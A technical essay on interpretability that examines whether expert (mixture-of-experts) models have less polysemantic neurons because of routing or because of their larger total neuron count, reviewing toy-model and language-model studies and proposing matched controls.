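# Separating the effect of routing from the effect of extra neurons when comparing polysemanticity in expert and dense models

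## What is compared, and why the comparison is confounded

Polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated properties of the input, is a central obstacle for interpretability research, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its parts. A dense language model runs every token (a word or a piece of one) through all the neurons of its feed-forward layers. A mixture-of-experts model, or expert model, divides those layers into blocks called experts and runs each token through only a few of them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that neurons in expert models look less polysemantic than neurons in dense models similar in size to the part of the expert model that runs on each token. They credited the routing of tokens to experts. But expert models also have many more neurons in total, and the extra neurons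 might lower polysemanticity even without routing. The comparison is confounded because routing and the number of neurons change together, so it cannot show which of them produced the result.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. The vector's length is called the residual width. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers work on each token separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, which usually gives a longer list of numbers. It then applies a nonlinear activation function to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the residual width. Each entry in the intermediate list, after the activation function, is a neuron. In the simplest design, a neuron has one set of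 weights for reading from the vector and another for writing back. The SwiGLU design, common in current models, adds a third set and lets a neuron take negative or positive values.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "inside a LaTeX formula", but the word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and leans towards the last, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition is awkward here because it assumes that larger networks give features their own neurons, which is one of the claims in dispute.

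A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron values. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. It is easily confused with polysemanticity, but an example with a two-neuron layer is enough to show the difference.

Suppose the layer represents two features, "inside a LaTeX formula" and "written in German", each with its own neuron. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, LaTeX text sets the two neurons to (0.71, 0.71), and German text sets them to (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are now polysemantic, because each responds to both features. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still at right angles. A later layer that projects onto the LaTeX direction reads the LaTeX feature exactly, whatever the value of the German one.

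Five features that share two neurons are in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares networks with and without superposition. If the five features' directions are evenly spaced, they form a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. A readout along one direction then picks up interference from the other features, equal to 0.31 of the activity of each neighbour and −0.81 of the activity of each of the other two. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features, this pentagon appeared once each feature was absent 90 percent of the time. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three.

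Rare features share space because sharing produces less error than leaving one out. Shi and colleagues work through two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, each present with probability p. A readout that discards negative values is wrong only when both are present, so the total expected error is 2p². Reserving the dimension for one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

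When features outnumber neurons in a feed-forward layer, some neurons must serve several features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a layer may have no more features than dimensions, but represent them along axes rotated relative to the neurons. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Shi and colleagues describe another cause, which can occur even in a layer with neurons to spare. Random initial weights can place several features on one neuron, and training can leave them there. They add that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

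Papers on expert models do not always distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) measures overlap between feature directions and defines "more monosemantic" as having less superposition. In the ordinary sense, a monosemantic neuron is one that responds to a single feature. Herbst and colleagues measure how well single neurons predict a concept and infer superposition from that. The two papers therefore reach similar-sounding conclusions from measurements of different quantities.

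Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the dense model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the same token, "John", to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

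In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons of early image models. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that language-model neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), notes that the companion paper's sparsity figures all come from one expert model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Even a claim about neurons in general can therefore be affected by the confound.

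### How an expert layer works

An expert layer replaces one feed-forward layer with E smaller ones, the experts, and a router, a small network that chooses which experts process each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. The layer keeps the k highest scores, and a softmax function converts them into positive router weights that sum to one. If k is 2 and the top scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Some models apply the softmax to all E scores before choosing, so the chosen weights sum to less than one.

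Without a constraint, a router tends to send most inputs to a few experts, leaving the others undertrained. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, an extra training term that penalizes uneven use of the experts.

The active fraction, k/E, is the share of experts that a token uses, and a lower value means sparser routing. Active neurons are those in the experts chosen for one token, and total neurons are those in all the experts. Active and total parameters are the corresponding weight counts for the whole model. In a dense model, the active and total counts are the same.

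### One wide layer, mostly silent

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, the paper that introduced the model MoE-X, use an identity that makes the confound plain. Let x be the token's vector and let expert j have an input matrix Aⱼ and an output matrix Bⱼ. Its neurons are hⱼ = σ(Aⱼx), where σ is the activation function, and its output is Bⱼhⱼ. With router weights gⱼ, equal to zero for every expert the router passes over, the layer computes

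y = Σⱼ gⱼ(Bⱼhⱼ) = Σⱼ Bⱼ(gⱼhⱼ).

The second form only moves the number gⱼ past the matrix. Now place the output matrices side by side in one wide matrix B = [B₁ B₂ …], and stack the scaled neurons in one long vector h = (g₁h₁, g₂h₂, …). Multiplying a row of blocks by a column of blocks gives exactly the sum above, so

y = Bh.

This is the second half of an ordinary feed-forward layer whose neurons are all the experts' neurons together. The first half works the same way, with the matrices Aⱼ stacked on top of one another. An expert layer is therefore a single wide feed-forward layer in which, on each token, the router multiplies whole blocks of neurons by zero and rescales the rest. If every gⱼ is set to one, the layer becomes a wide dense layer.

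In Yang and colleagues' chess-playing models, the dense model has 4,096 neurons per layer. The expert models have eight experts of 2,048 neurons per layer and use two per token, so 4,096 of 16,384 neurons are active. The other 12,288 are set to zero on that token, including any that would have fired strongly if the router had selected their experts. In the version that used GELU, a smooth activation function that seldom returns exactly zero, about 4,091 of the 4,096 active neurons were non-zero per token, so nearly all the sparsity came from the router.

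Yang and colleagues gave the expert and dense models equal active parameters. This matched-active comparison is the natural choice for anyone concerned with running the models efficiently, since active parameters largely determine the computation per token. At equal residual width, each neuron has the same number of weights, so equal active parameters mean equal active neurons, and the expert layer has E/k times as many neurons in total. The expert layer therefore differs from the dense layer both in having more neurons and in using only some of them on each token.

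The same ratio complicates any trend with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B has an active fraction of 0.25, so its expert layers have four times as many neurons as a dense layer of equal active size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has an active fraction of about 0.06, so its expert layers have roughly sixteen times as many. If polysemanticity falls as the active fraction shrinks, the cause could be sparser routing or the extra neurons, since both increase together.

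### Routing, width, or both

The routing explanation is that the router itself reduces the need for superposition. Features that go to different experts occupy different blocks of the long vector h, so their directions have an inner product of zero. Chaudhari and colleagues observe this in small trained models, where the matrix of overlaps between features has one block per expert. A feature then has to share dimensions only with the other features in its own expert.

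Dividing a fixed number of neurons among experts does not change the ratio of features to neurons, so the absence of overlap between experts does not by itself relieve crowding inside one. Routing could still help by preventing a feature from spreading over the whole layer or by leading the model to represent fewer features. There is also evidence that a single expert handles many kinds of features. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied two released expert models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that estimate a model's features by breaking its activity into many rarely active parts. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted the router's choice and grouped them by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would show one group, and random assignment would give about 16.6. The averages for the two models were 10.8 and 11.3. Lasy and colleagues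 suggest that unrelated features can share an expert with little harm because they rarely occur together, which is also why features in superposition can share neurons.

The width explanation is that the extra neurons reduce polysemanticity, as they would in a dense layer. If a layer has to represent 20,000 features, it has almost five features per neuron with 4,096 neurons and about 1.2 with 16,384. Yang and colleagues credit width together with sparse activation, reasoning that a wide layer has room to assign distinct neurons to distinct features. Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, report less interference when they add neurons without a router and keep the number of non-zero weights fixed.

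The weak point is the assumption that the number of features stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about people who are only modestly famous, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. With so many rare features available, a wider layer might represent more of them instead of spreading the same features over more neurons.

The mixed explanation is that extra neurons help only because a router makes them usable. It comes from an argument by Elhage and colleagues about computation. In a dense layer every neuron uses computation on every token, so having one neuron serve ten rare features saves computation. If only the neurons that fire used computation, ten dedicated neurons would use no more than the shared one, except on tokens where several of the features occur together, and on those tokens the features would interfere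 in the shared neuron. An expert model comes closer to this than a dense one because it computes only the chosen blocks. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected less superposition in expert models, though they called the limit in which silent neurons use no computation "likely too optimistic". Shi and colleagues found no direct empirical test of the prediction, although the comparisons by Chaudhari and colleagues and by Herbst and colleagues are clearly relevant to it.

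"Usable" can mean two things in this argument. On the first reading, a dense layer with 16,384 neurons would be just as clean, but few developers would pay to run it. On the second, the additional neurons come to hold separate features during training only if a router keeps most of them inactive. For an experiment that ignores cost, the first reading is the same as the width explanation, so only the second is a separate hypothesis about what the network learns.

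Two more models would help distinguish the hypotheses. The first, a wide dense control, has the same residual width and as many neurons per layer as all the experts combined (16,384 in the chess example). The second divides the dense model's 4,096 neurons into eight experts of 512. If width is responsible, the wide dense control should be about as clean as the original expert model, and the small expert model should be no cleaner than the original dense model. If routing is responsible, the small expert model should be about as clean as the original expert model, and the wide dense control should be no cleaner than the original dense model. If the additional neurons need a router during training, both new models should be less clean than the original expert model.

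### What depends on the answer

Elhage and colleagues want an inventory of a model's features because it could help establish that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. When neurons do not match features, researchers have to extract the features afterwards, typically by training sparse autoencoders for every layer, which takes a lot of compute. Herbst and colleagues present expert models as a way to reduce this need. Whether that is good advice for someone choosing an architecture depends on whether routing or extra neurons explain the difference in polysemanticity.

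An expert model has to store all its experts, so the expert layers in the chess example take four times the memory of the dense ones. If routing is what makes neurons more monosemantic, a developer without that much memory could still benefit by dividing the existing neurons into experts. If width is responsible, dividing them would not help, but a developer with computation to spare could use a wide dense model and avoid training a router. Herbst and colleagues expect the industry's move towards sparser routing to make models more monosemantic. If width is the explanation, this should happen only where sparser routing comes with more neurons in total, and lowering k without changing the experts should bring no improvement.

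## What extra neurons do without a router

In small networks trained on artificial data, widening a layer gives more features their own neuron, even without a router. The most direct evidence is in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022). The effect is harder to establish in dense language models, because larger models also learn more features and researchers disagree about how polysemantic dense neurons are.

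### Widening a toy network

Jermyn and colleagues generated 512 artificial features. Each appeared in one input in 64 on average, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a typical input contained eight of them. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, which were the network's only input. The network passed them through a layer of k neurons with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and then through an output matrix. Changing k doesn't alter the features or the input width, so it isolates the effect of neuron count. A wide dense control isolates the same effect in a language model.

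The main task was to recover the strengths of all 512 features. In a second task, the network had to produce a different random compression of the same features. In a third, the network received the differences between two sets of features and had to return the absolute value of each. The useful features are known in all three tasks, unlike in a language model, so Jermyn and colleagues could check every neuron against every feature.

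To score neuron i, they switched on one feature at a time at full strength. If hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the neuron's activation when only feature j is on, the score is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to four scores 0.25. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. It is strict, since a neuron that responds to a second feature at only 1 percent of its main response scores 0.990 and fails. But testing features one at a time is lenient in another way. It misses overlaps too weak to make the neuron fire alone, which might do so together when an input contains eight features.

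Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons in the recovery task from 16 to more than 512. Error fell until there were about as many neurons as features and then almost levelled off, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that narrowly missed the cutoff. A layer with modestly more neurons than features can therefore have a monosemantic neuron for practically every feature.

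The share of neurons that were monosemantic, by contrast, peaked at one neuron per feature. In the 1,024-neuron network, 513 neurons, or just over half, were monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest networks. As the results stand, researchers who count features with their own neuron would conclude that widening beyond 512 neurons helps, while those who report the percentage of monosemantic neurons might conclude that it does not.

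The learning rate also affected how many neurons were monosemantic. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same error at different learning rates, but with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and a negative one acts as a threshold that screens out weak interference from other features. When Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases of about −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried.

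With that start, many neurons became monosemantic even in layers with fewer neurons than features. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher error at 256, 384 and 512 neurons, but lower error above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that polysemanticity is how a network compensates for having too few neurons. The learning-rate result shows that two models with equal loss can differ in polysemanticity because of how they were trained. In a comparison of expert and dense models, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the router.

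Some polysemanticity was not caused by a shortage of neurons. In the networks with negative initial biases, 33 polysemantic neurons remained when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Together these neurons added a small correction to the output for every feature, and the size of that task depends on the input width.

Inputs with many features were a more serious obstacle. With 1,024 neurons for 512 features, almost no monosemantic neurons were left once a typical input contained about 128 features, twice the 64 input dimensions. At that density the input no longer carries enough information to recover the features exactly, and adding neurons cannot restore it. An expert layer and its wide dense control take input vectors of the same length, so this limit applies to both.

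### The cost of width

Each neuron in the recovery task has 64 input weights and 512 output weights, so doubling the neurons doubles the computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this by training networks with a fixed random set of connections left out. Even modest sparsity raised the error so much that a fully connected layer did better for the same computation. They thought a more sophisticated method might succeed. Kong and colleagues later gave this some support by reducing interference while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed.

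Routing saves computation differently, by skipping neurons instead of connections, which is why Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in expert models. In the toy network, a typical input contains eight features, so about eight dedicated neurons and the 65 shared ones, roughly 7 percent of a 1,024-neuron layer, would do most of the computation. A router that switches whole blocks on and off could capture only part of the possible saving, and only if the neurons for features that occur together were in the same few blocks.

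### Counting chance collisions

A simplified null model shows how much extra neurons alone could reduce feature sharing. The model assigns each of 96 features to one neuron at random, independently of the others, and leaves out any later effects of training. The features form 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 pairs. In a layer of m neurons, each pair shares a neuron with probability 1/m, so the expected number of sharing pairs is 4,560/m. The same calculation applies within each expert. The last column of the table divides by layer size so that layers of different widths can be compared.

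| Layer | Features in each block | Expected sharing pairs | Pairs per 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 neurons | 96 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Eight experts of 50 neurons | 12 | 10.56 | 10.56 |
| Dense, 3,200 neurons | 96 | 1.425 | 0.178 |
| Eight experts of 400 neurons | 12 | 1.32 | 0.165 |
| Eight experts of 400 neurons | 24 (each feature in two experts) | 5.52 | 0.69 |
| Eight experts of 400 neurons | 96 (each feature in every expert) | 91.2 | 11.4 |

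Almost all of the drop from 11.4 to 1.32 comes from the extra neurons. Widening the dense layer to 3,200 neurons lowers the figure to 1.425, and dividing those neurons among experts lowers it by only another 0.1. That further drop comes from dividing the features evenly. With twelve features per expert, 528 pairs could collide. Assigning features to experts at random would leave 570 such pairs on average, which gives 1.425 again. Dividing the original 400 neurons into eight experts, without adding any, lowers the figure only from 11.4 to 10.56.

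The extra neurons help an expert model only if the router divides the features among the experts. If every expert has to hold all 96, each is as crowded as the original dense layer. Partial duplication also increases sharing. If each feature has to be in two experts, the expert layer has about four times as many sharing pairs as a dense layer of the same total width. Some duplication is plausible in a language model because features such as "end of a sentence" are useful in all kinds of text. An expert model could therefore be less polysemantic than a dense model with equal active neurons and still be more polysemantic than its wide dense control.

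Lecomte and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* how training can preserve chance collisions. If training undid them, as it could in principle, the null model would be irrelevant. They worked with small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and penalized the total activity of the neurons. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, while learning strengthens them in proportion to their size, so the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature usually ends up representing it alone.

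Two features sometimes start strongest on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and the stronger feature displaces the other. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative, the output ReLU discards it, and both features stay. About half of these pairs continue to share a neuron, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over that range closely matched the formula.

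However, each training input contained only one feature, so the model never had to tell apart two features that shared a neuron and appeared together. If features often occurred together, training would favor separating them more strongly.

Shi and colleagues caution that a list of what each neuron responds to cannot show whether polysemanticity arose from a shortage of neurons or by chance. A shortage ends once there is one neuron for every feature, but chance collisions keep becoming rarer as the layer widens. A wide dense control could therefore keep becoming less polysemantic well after it has enough neurons.

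### Larger dense models

All of these calculations fix the number of features, but a language model has no such limit. Larger models also usually have more layers and residual width, not just more neurons, so comparing models of different sizes is a poor substitute for widening one layer. Yang and colleagues came closer to that in their chess study by varying dense width.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues studied seven dense Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. They tested more than 100 features with sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a feature from the activations of a limited number of neurons. They lowered the limit from 256 neurons to one to see how concentrated each feature was.

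On average, the larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons. Features for programming languages and facts about people followed this trend, but those for parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and for some of the simplest text features the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Probes also had more neurons and layers to choose from in the larger models, which could have raised those models' scores even if their typical neuron was no less polysemantic.

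Gurnee and colleagues think that larger models use some of their extra neurons to represent rarer features and others to split features into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Each of these neurons could be more monosemantic than the original, yet a single-neuron probe for "all capitals" would score lower on the larger model.

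Compound words show why extra neurons may do little to reduce polysemanticity. Gurnee and colleagues looked for early-layer neurons that respond to pairs such as "social security" but not to either word in other pairs. They found many, but on a wider range of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The number of possible phrases far exceeds the number of neurons at any realistic size. Phrases that share neurons also rarely interfere, because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so a model has little to gain by giving each phrase its own neuron, however many neurons it has.

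Larger dense models use their extra neurons. inneratom-ai kept only the most strongly activated neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and measured how many a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In all four dense families tested, larger models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Total neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed per token rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

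These figures measure activity, and a rarely needed neuron can still be polysemantic. But they fit poorly with the idea that a larger model spreads the same features over more neurons. If it did, the number of neurons needed per token should stop rising once each feature had its own neuron. The increase fits better with larger models representing more features at once, although additional layers probably account for part of it.

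Results from vision models do not clearly support the width explanation either. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from human participants about 767 units in nine models, and found no effect of scale on how interpretable the units were. But the models also differed in design, which could have hidden an effect of size.

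Cammarata reduced that problem by retraining versions of one image model, InceptionV1, over a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons were broadly understandable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Architecture affected interpretability far more than size did. Changes that help deep layers learn raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the original model's last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 percent, with the same model size and training data.

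On this account, a network short of neurons merges related features instead of unrelated ones. That conflicts with the toy result, perhaps because the data differ. The 512 features in Jermyn and colleagues' data occur independently, so their network has no broader categories to represent when neurons run short. Real images and text contain many such categories. Toy networks may therefore overstate how much a shortage of neurons mixes unrelated features, and so how much extra neurons can reduce that mixing. Cammarata's evidence is informal and depends on judgements of what is easy to interpret, so it cannot settle the matter.

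### How clean dense neurons already are

The size of any improvement also depends on how interpretable the neurons were to begin with, and estimates of that have changed greatly. According to Cammarata, a 2023 OpenAI project that automatically generated explanations of neurons found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

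Cammarata's preliminary audits of the dense model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The models, the tools and the definition of a clean neuron all changed between the 2023 and 2026 estimates, so the large increase in clean neurons is weak evidence about the effect of model size. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the figure.

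The scoring may explain some of the earlier pessimism. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to text containing words with several meanings. In about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, the inputs shared a word form. A neuron that detects the word "bank" would be scored as polysemantic because it fires on text about both rivers and money.

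In the same paper, between 18 and 32 percent of the active features in sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 did not distinguish between senses of a word. Quadrupling the number of features from 32,000 to 128,000, without a router, did not separate the meanings any better, though an autoencoder's features are not the model's own neurons.

Two other recent studies also find dense neurons more orderly than is usually assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. A sparse description can still use polysemantic neurons, so this doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic. Shone and Dunlap, who judged neurons by their outputs, reported a figure of about 1 percent. Neither a router nor extra neurons could lower that by much,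 so an experiment that used this measure would probably find no difference worth explaining.

Cammarata adds that dense and expert models seem roughly similar in how clean their neurons are, which appears to contradict Herbst and colleagues. The findings may be compatible, because Cammarata asked whether a neuron has one main job, whereas Herbst and colleagues tested how well single neurons predict a chosen concept. A neuron that responds to every kind of car has one job but predicts "sports car" poorly. If expert models differ mainly in having more specific neurons, they would score higher on Herbst and colleagues' test and about the same on Cammarata's.

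## Choosing what to hold equal between the models

A dense model and an expert model cannot be equal in every respect, so anyone comparing them has to choose which quantities to match. Herbst and colleagues roughly matched active parameters, while Chaudhari and colleagues matched total parameters in toy models. The table lists the main options.

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers | What can still differ |
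|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Which design has cleaner neurons for a given number of weights used per token? | Total neurons, memory |
| Total parameters | Which design has cleaner neurons for a given amount of memory? | Computation per token, residual width, total neurons |
| Active neurons | What changes when a router picks the same number of neurons from a larger pool? | Total neurons, memory |
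| Total neurons | What does routing add when both layers have the same pool of neurons? | Active neurons, computation per token |
| Computation per token | Which design has cleaner neurons for a given running cost? | Total neurons, memory |
| Training tokens | Which design has cleaner neurons after the same amount of text? | Training computation, training per neuron |
| Loss | Which design has cleaner neurons at a given level of performance? | Size, length of training |

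A matched-active comparison cannot separate routing from width, because the expert model can have any number of extra neurons without breaking the match. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure expert models, defines such a match as one where the number of experts used per token, multiplied by the size of one expert as a fraction of the dense layer, equals one. This rule does not limit the total number of experts. If Yang and colleagues had used 64 experts of the same size instead of eight, their chess model would have had 32 times as many neurons per layer as the dense one instead of four times, with almost no extra computation.

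The width explanation depends on a difference in total neurons, and only matching the models on total neurons removes that difference. The expert model then necessarily has fewer active neurons and needs less computation than the dense model. An experiment on routing should keep those differences, because routing leaves some neurons inactive.

When both models train on the same number of tokens, a dense neuron learns from all of them, but a neuron in an expert layer learns only from those routed to its expert. If the experts are used evenly, that share equals the active fraction. Training the expert model for longer would make up for this, but it would then see more text than the dense model.

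Matching loss is awkward because routing and extra neurons can both lower it. To make the losses equal, an experimenter has to shrink one model or stop its training early, which brings back a difference in size or training. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows how much the choice of what to match can matter. Its sparse model has no router but keeps only the most active neurons on each token. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description and then used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored about 0.87, compared with 0.565 for a minimal dense model, 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss, and 0.667 for a dense model with the same width.

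The paper attributes the gain to sparsity, not width. The sparse model clearly leads both baselines, by 0.26 over the loss-matched model and 0.20 over the width-matched one. Anyone who had trained only the loss-matched baseline would have credited sparsity with the full 0.26, although width alone can produce 0.06 of it.

### Counting parameters and neurons

A plain feed-forward neuron has 2d weights, d for reading and d for writing, where d is the residual width. A gated neuron, as in SwiGLU, has 3d because it has an extra set of reading weights. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which introduced SwiGLU, therefore gives gated layers two thirds as many neurons as plain ones to keep parameters equal. A plain layer of 4,096 neurons has as many weights as a gated layer of about 2,731.

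Let c be 2 for plain neurons and 3 for gated ones. For a dense layer with m neurons, and an expert layer with E experts of s neurons each, of which the router picks k, the counts are

dense layer: cdm

expert layer, total: cdEs + dE

expert layer, active: cdks + dE.

The term dE counts the router's weights and is usually negligible. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing, so they belong in both the active and the total count.

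If c and d are the same in both models, they cancel, so equal active parameters in the layer mean m = ks, and equal total parameters mean m = Es, apart from the router. If d differs, the model with the larger residual width gets fewer neurons for the same number of weights. It also has more weights elsewhere, because attention typically takes about 4d² weights per layer, and the vocabulary table, which stores one vector for each possible token, takes d weights per entry.

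Computation per token is nearly proportional to the number of active parameters. A forward pass takes about two operations per active weight, plus attention operations that increase with the residual width and the length of the text. Two models with equal active parameters but different residual widths can therefore differ somewhat in computation.

Some pairs of released models avoid the problem of unequal residual width. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the expert model OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-2 1B, which both have 16 layers and a residual width of 2,048. They have similar numbers of active parameters, but the expert model has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons in each layer, so the total neuron counts still differ greatly.

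### Matching parameters without matching neurons

Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, compared an expert model with two dense models, one matching its active parameters and the other its total parameters. All three have four layers of SwiGLU neurons and trained on the same 426 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The expert model's router picks two of four experts for each token. Wael trained each model from three random seeds and measured its loss on held-out stories. Wael did not measure polysemanticity, but the paper's appendix gives the layer sizes needed to count the neurons.

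| | Dense, active match | Expert model | Dense, total match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 14.89 million | 21.06 million | 21.06 million |
| Active parameters | 14.89 million | 14.77 million | 21.06 million |
| Residual width | 320 | 256 | 384 |
| Weights per neuron | 960 | 768 | 1,152 |
| Total neurons per layer | 1,120 | 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 | 1,728 |
| Active neurons per layer | 1,120 | 2,048 | 1,728 |
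| Mean loss | 1.6545 | 1.5788 | 1.5608 |

The expert model beat the active-matched dense model by 0.076 and lost to the total-matched one by 0.018. Across the three seeds, the first gap ranged from 0.074 to 0.078 and the second from 0.016 to 0.020, so neither is likely to be due to chance. As the models were trained on more text, the expert model's lead over the active-matched model grew, and its deficit against the total-matched model shrank but did not disappear.

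The parameter counts match closely, but the neuron counts differ in both comparisons. Wael resized the dense models partly by changing their residual width. The total-matched dense model has a width of 384, so each neuron takes 1.5 times as many parameters as in the expert model, and the vocabulary table takes 11.5 million parameters instead of 7.7 million. As a result, this dense model has 1,728 neurons per layer, compared with the expert model's 4,096. Even on a single token, the expert model uses more neurons than this dense model has.

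If the expert model's neurons proved the least polysemantic, neither comparison would rule out the extra neurons as the explanation, because the expert model has 3.7 times as many neurons per layer as one dense model and 2.4 times as many as the other. Residual width could also matter, since a longer input vector might by itself make neurons less polysemantic. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, monosemantic neurons almost disappeared when the input carried too many features for its length.

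Keeping the residual width at 256 would have avoided both problems. A dense model of that width with 4,096 neurons per layer has as many parameters as the expert model, except for the router's, which number about 4,000 out of 21 million. It matches both total parameters and total neurons, and is the wide dense control for this expert model. Each of Wael's training runs took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card, so adding this control would take little compute.

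Expert models can outperform dense models with the same total parameters. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 200 models of about two billion parameters each, not counting the vocabulary table. With total parameters and training computation both equal, expert models beat the dense model if they used between about 15 and 48 percent of their parameters on each token. Wael's expert model uses 53 percent by the same count, just outside that range. The best models used about 20 percent. Because they used less computation per token, they needed 4.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same total computation. In larger models, Li and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of text could supply the extra tokens with only a slight loss in performance.

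Even this stricter match does not fix the number of neurons, because Li and colleagues optimized the shape of each design separately. They settled on about 22 neurons per residual dimension in their expert layers and used 2.77 in ordinary feed-forward layers. By their parameter formula, a dense model with the same depth and 2.77 neurons per residual dimension would have to be about 2.4 times as wide as the expert model to match its total parameters. It would still have less than a third as many neurons per layer.

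### A near match in total neurons

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, came much closer to equal neuron counts, although they were testing whether router design affects performance. Their expert layers contain 1,024 experts of one plain neuron each, and the router picks 12 of them for each token. One dense baseline matches the expert model's computation and therefore has only 12 neurons per layer, a size they admit nobody would use in practice. The other matches the expert model's total parameters and has 1,120 neurons per layer. The 96 extra neurons make up for the parameters that the expert model uses for routing.

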